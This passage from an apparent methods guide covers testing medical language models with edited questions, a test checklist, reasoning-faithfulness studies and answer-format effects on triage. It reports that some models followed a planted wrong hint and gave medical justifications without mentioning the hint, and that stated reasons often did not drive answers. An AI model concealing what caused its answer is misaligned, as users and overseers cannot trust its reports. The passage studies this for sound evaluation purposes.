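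By the same arithmetic, a model that answers each version of a medical question correctly 95% of the time will get both versions right only about 90% of the time, if its errors are independent. To see how much of a low pair score comes from the edit, a tester can also score pairs of the original and a paraphrase. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families of questions, because the four variants of a question are not independent. For a medical test, that means resampling each original question together with all its edited versions.

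### A checklist for a sound test

1. Before running a model, write down the correct answer to every edited question and the answer you would expect from a model that ignores the edit.
2. Search the whole question for traces of the old fact, including other units, later mentions and options that no longer make sense.
3. Have two clinicians answer the edited questions without seeing the key. Report how many questions you dropped and why.
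4. On the same questions, run at least one edit that changes the right answer and one that doesn't. For a NOTA substitution, add the version where "none" replaces a wrong option.
5. Add a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the targeted edit, and have the clinicians check that it keeps the meaning.
6. Tell the model whether to take the case as true and whether the right answer may be missing. Use the same instructions for every version.
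7. Run every version several times, including the original, with the same settings.
8. Record separately how often the model moves to the target, keeps the old answer, chooses something else or declines to answer.
9. Publish the losses and gains for each model, with intervals that treat all versions of a question as one unit. Allow for the number of comparisons.
10. Give the same questions to physicians, with no physician seeing two versions of one case.
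11. Publish the exact model names, dates, prompts, settings and raw answers, so that others can check the scoring.

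## Checking the reasoning behind the chosen letter

A letter alone can't show why a model chose it. Asking the model to write out its reasoning, or to answer in its own words, can separate failures that look the same on the answer sheet. Suppose the man in the heparin question weighs 100 kg, so the correct answer is A, 3,000 units:

| What the model writes | Letter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
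| 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 | B | It missed the new weight |
| He weighs 100 kg, but 1,500 units is a safer first dose | B | It noticed the weight and gave it too little importance |
| 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 | B | It calculated correctly and picked the wrong option |
| 60 × 50 = 3,000 | A | It used the old weight and left out the concentration |

Scoring only the chosen letter can give a model credit for poor reasoning, as a finance study shows. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary facts from exam-style questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On the English questions, four models chose "none" 85–89% of the time, but their explanations identified the missing fact in only 8–29% of cases.

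### What GPT-5 wrote when it was wrong

Chen and colleagues sorted errors on MedEinst, their set of edited diagnostic cases, into three types. In *blindness*, the model never mentions the decisive finding in its written reasoning. In *underthinking*, it mentions the finding but analyses it too little. In *overthinking*, it explains the finding away, for instance by inventing a mechanism that fits it to the old diagnosis. GPT-5's errors were about 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking.

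The three figures add up to 100%, so the last two are probably shares of all GPT-5's errors, although the paper describes them as shares of the cases in which it acknowledged the finding. If they are shares of all errors, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in about 65% of the cases it got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness".

GPT-5 assigned the labels, including those for its own errors. Human experts checked a subset, with agreement above 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels depend on the answer key, and the scheme has no category for defensible disagreement with it, such as still favoring a diagnosis of collapsed lung in the chest-pain case.

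Blindness is the easiest type to detect, but a model can use a fact without mentioning it, or leave out a fact that makes no difference. The second problem appears in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, which reversed a word such as "acute", negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the new wording and the answer stayed the same.

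Some of these cases look like real misreadings. When a question about acute mountain sickness was changed to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form. But two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. So keeping the answer was usually reasonable, and there is little need to discuss a change in the patient's age that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

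### Removing the facts a model cites

A tester can go further by removing a fact the model cites and asking again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only 10–12% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated steps often didn't influence the answer.

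However, "removing a step" here means deleting part of the question, so the result has the same weakness as those from other deletions. In the paper's example, a baby has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells would support the diagnosis.

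Removals did more harm than good for every model, although Afolabi and colleagues report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. For GPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones per 100 questions, so removals corrected about 2 answers and spoiled about 5. They corrected about 2 and spoiled about 8 for Gemini, and corrected about 2 and spoiled about 9 for Claude. The same arithmetic shows that the paper's table is right to give Claude's loss of accuracy as 8 points, and that the 1 point given in the text is wrong.

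*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, repeats a milder version of the claim, that removals helped about as often as they harmed. Its more general point, that an explanation can be correct and complete without having caused the answer, still holds.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models, most of them small or low-cost. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and later justify them in clinical language. A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so any edit, or even a second run, is more likely to change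 them.

The study's paraphrase results support the simpler explanation. For three of the six models, rewording the question changed at least as many answers as removing a concept. OpenBioLLM changed 51% of its answers after a paraphrase and 28% after a removal. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, the figures were 14% and 33%, so the removed concepts probably mattered there. The paraphrases rewrote the whole question, so they are not a matched baseline, but they show that the 23.3% means little without one.

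### Comparing what matters with what the model cites

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured both how much each concept affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it. GPT-4o listed the concepts in 30 MedQA vignettes and rewrote each vignette without one concept at a time. The model under test answered every version 50 times. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of option *k* in the original and *P*′(*k*) the probability after the removal, the concept's effect is

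effect = Σ *P*′(*k*) log[*P*′(*k*)/*P*(*k*)]

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, from which the JSD in the previous section is built, and it is 0 if the removal changes nothing. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the rates at which the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

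GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are too wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) to rank the three models, all of which are now old.

One vignette describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, insists that she is fat, and refuses food and fluids. The task is to choose the best long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers of any concept in the case (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

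Citing her vital signs is reasonable because they support the diagnosis, even if the other findings would have been enough. Leaving out the most influential concept is the more worrying mismatch, unless the measured effect is just a response to the changed wording.

### When the explanation leaves out the cause

Inserting a hint gives clearer evidence of omission, because the tester knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions, pointing to a wrong option:

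| Model | Correct without a hint (%) | Correct with a wrong hint (%) | Chose the hinted option (%) | Mentioned the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Following the hint isn't always a failure, since someone who states the correct answer may want the model to explain it. But GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. The researchers searched for set phrases about the hint, so they may have missed subtler mentions. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

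Other cues had little effect. When the answer to all three worked examples in the prompt was B, the models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time.

A model's written reasoning is another output, not a log of the computation behind its answer, and much of that computation never becomes text. A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by editing the case. If the stated reason for a dose is that the man weighs 100 kg, changing his weight to 80 kg should change the dose to 2,400 units.

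Expert readers can't fill this gap, because they can judge whether an explanation is sound but not whether it produced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate replies from GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from an online medical forum, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models scored 4.10, 4.06 and 4.02 respectively for logical consistency, but 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49 for medical accuracy. The physicians therefore rated Claude's and Gemini's replies as less accurate than GPT-5's but almost as logical. They rated only the forum replies, so these scores don't measure the quality of the MedQA explanations.

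### When the answer format changes the result

Free-text answers can also show whether the list of options caused the error. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In their prompt, they required a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and banned clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such results depend on the format.

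In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely. The count rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

That looks like strong evidence against forced letters, but the effect reversed when the researchers ran six models on the original study's 60 vignettes. They used the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's voice:

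| Wording | Answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases (%) | Not urgent enough, four clear emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

Scoring probably accounts for part of the 50%. Two AI judges converted each free-text answer to a letter, and every answer scored as too mild was a C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For a patient with symptoms of a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. No single letter covers all of that advice. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers agreed with at least one judge about what each answer recommended, but preferred a level of care within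 the answer key's range in only six.

In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the format and "not model capability". The current title uses "not only", and they no longer claim that natural conversation generally fixes triage. The models also wrote a new response in each format, so their advice may have changed as well as its wording.

### Where the letter goes wrong

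*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* examines the internals of three small open models to find where their lettered and free-text answers diverge. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in free text on the same cases. In 14 cases, only its free-text answer was right, and each time it had picked B, a visit within a few weeks, when the patient needed one within 24–48 hours. Its average score with letters rose to 69.8% when the researchers shuffled them, so most of its loss seems to come from how it matched its advice to the original list. The other two models did slightly better with letters than in free text.

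The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to pick out features that respond to medical text. These features were active while the model processed the patient's story in both formats, but inactive at the position where it chose the letter.

The features only distinguish medical text from other text, so they can't show whether the model still had information about the patient when it chose the letter. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity whether a case was an emergency. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these scored at least 0.95 on the story. At the letter position, much of the information about urgency was still present in the two Gemma models, where the classifiers scored 0.87 (Gemma 3 4B) and 0.84 (Gemma 3 12B), but they scored only 0.53 for Qwen3-8B.

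The similarity during the case is also partly guaranteed, because these models process text from left to right and the instruction to give a letter comes afterwards. In the smallest model, altering features linked to the format changed at most two of 60 answers. The inactive medical features may therefore accompany the wrong letters without causing them.

Testers without access to a model's internals can look for the same kind of error by asking for the answer before showing the options. In the heparin question, a model that first writes "3,000 units" and then picks B has matched its result to the wrong option. But asking the model to state the dose first may prompt a calculation it would otherwise skip, so the tester should also run the ordinary version in a separate conversation.
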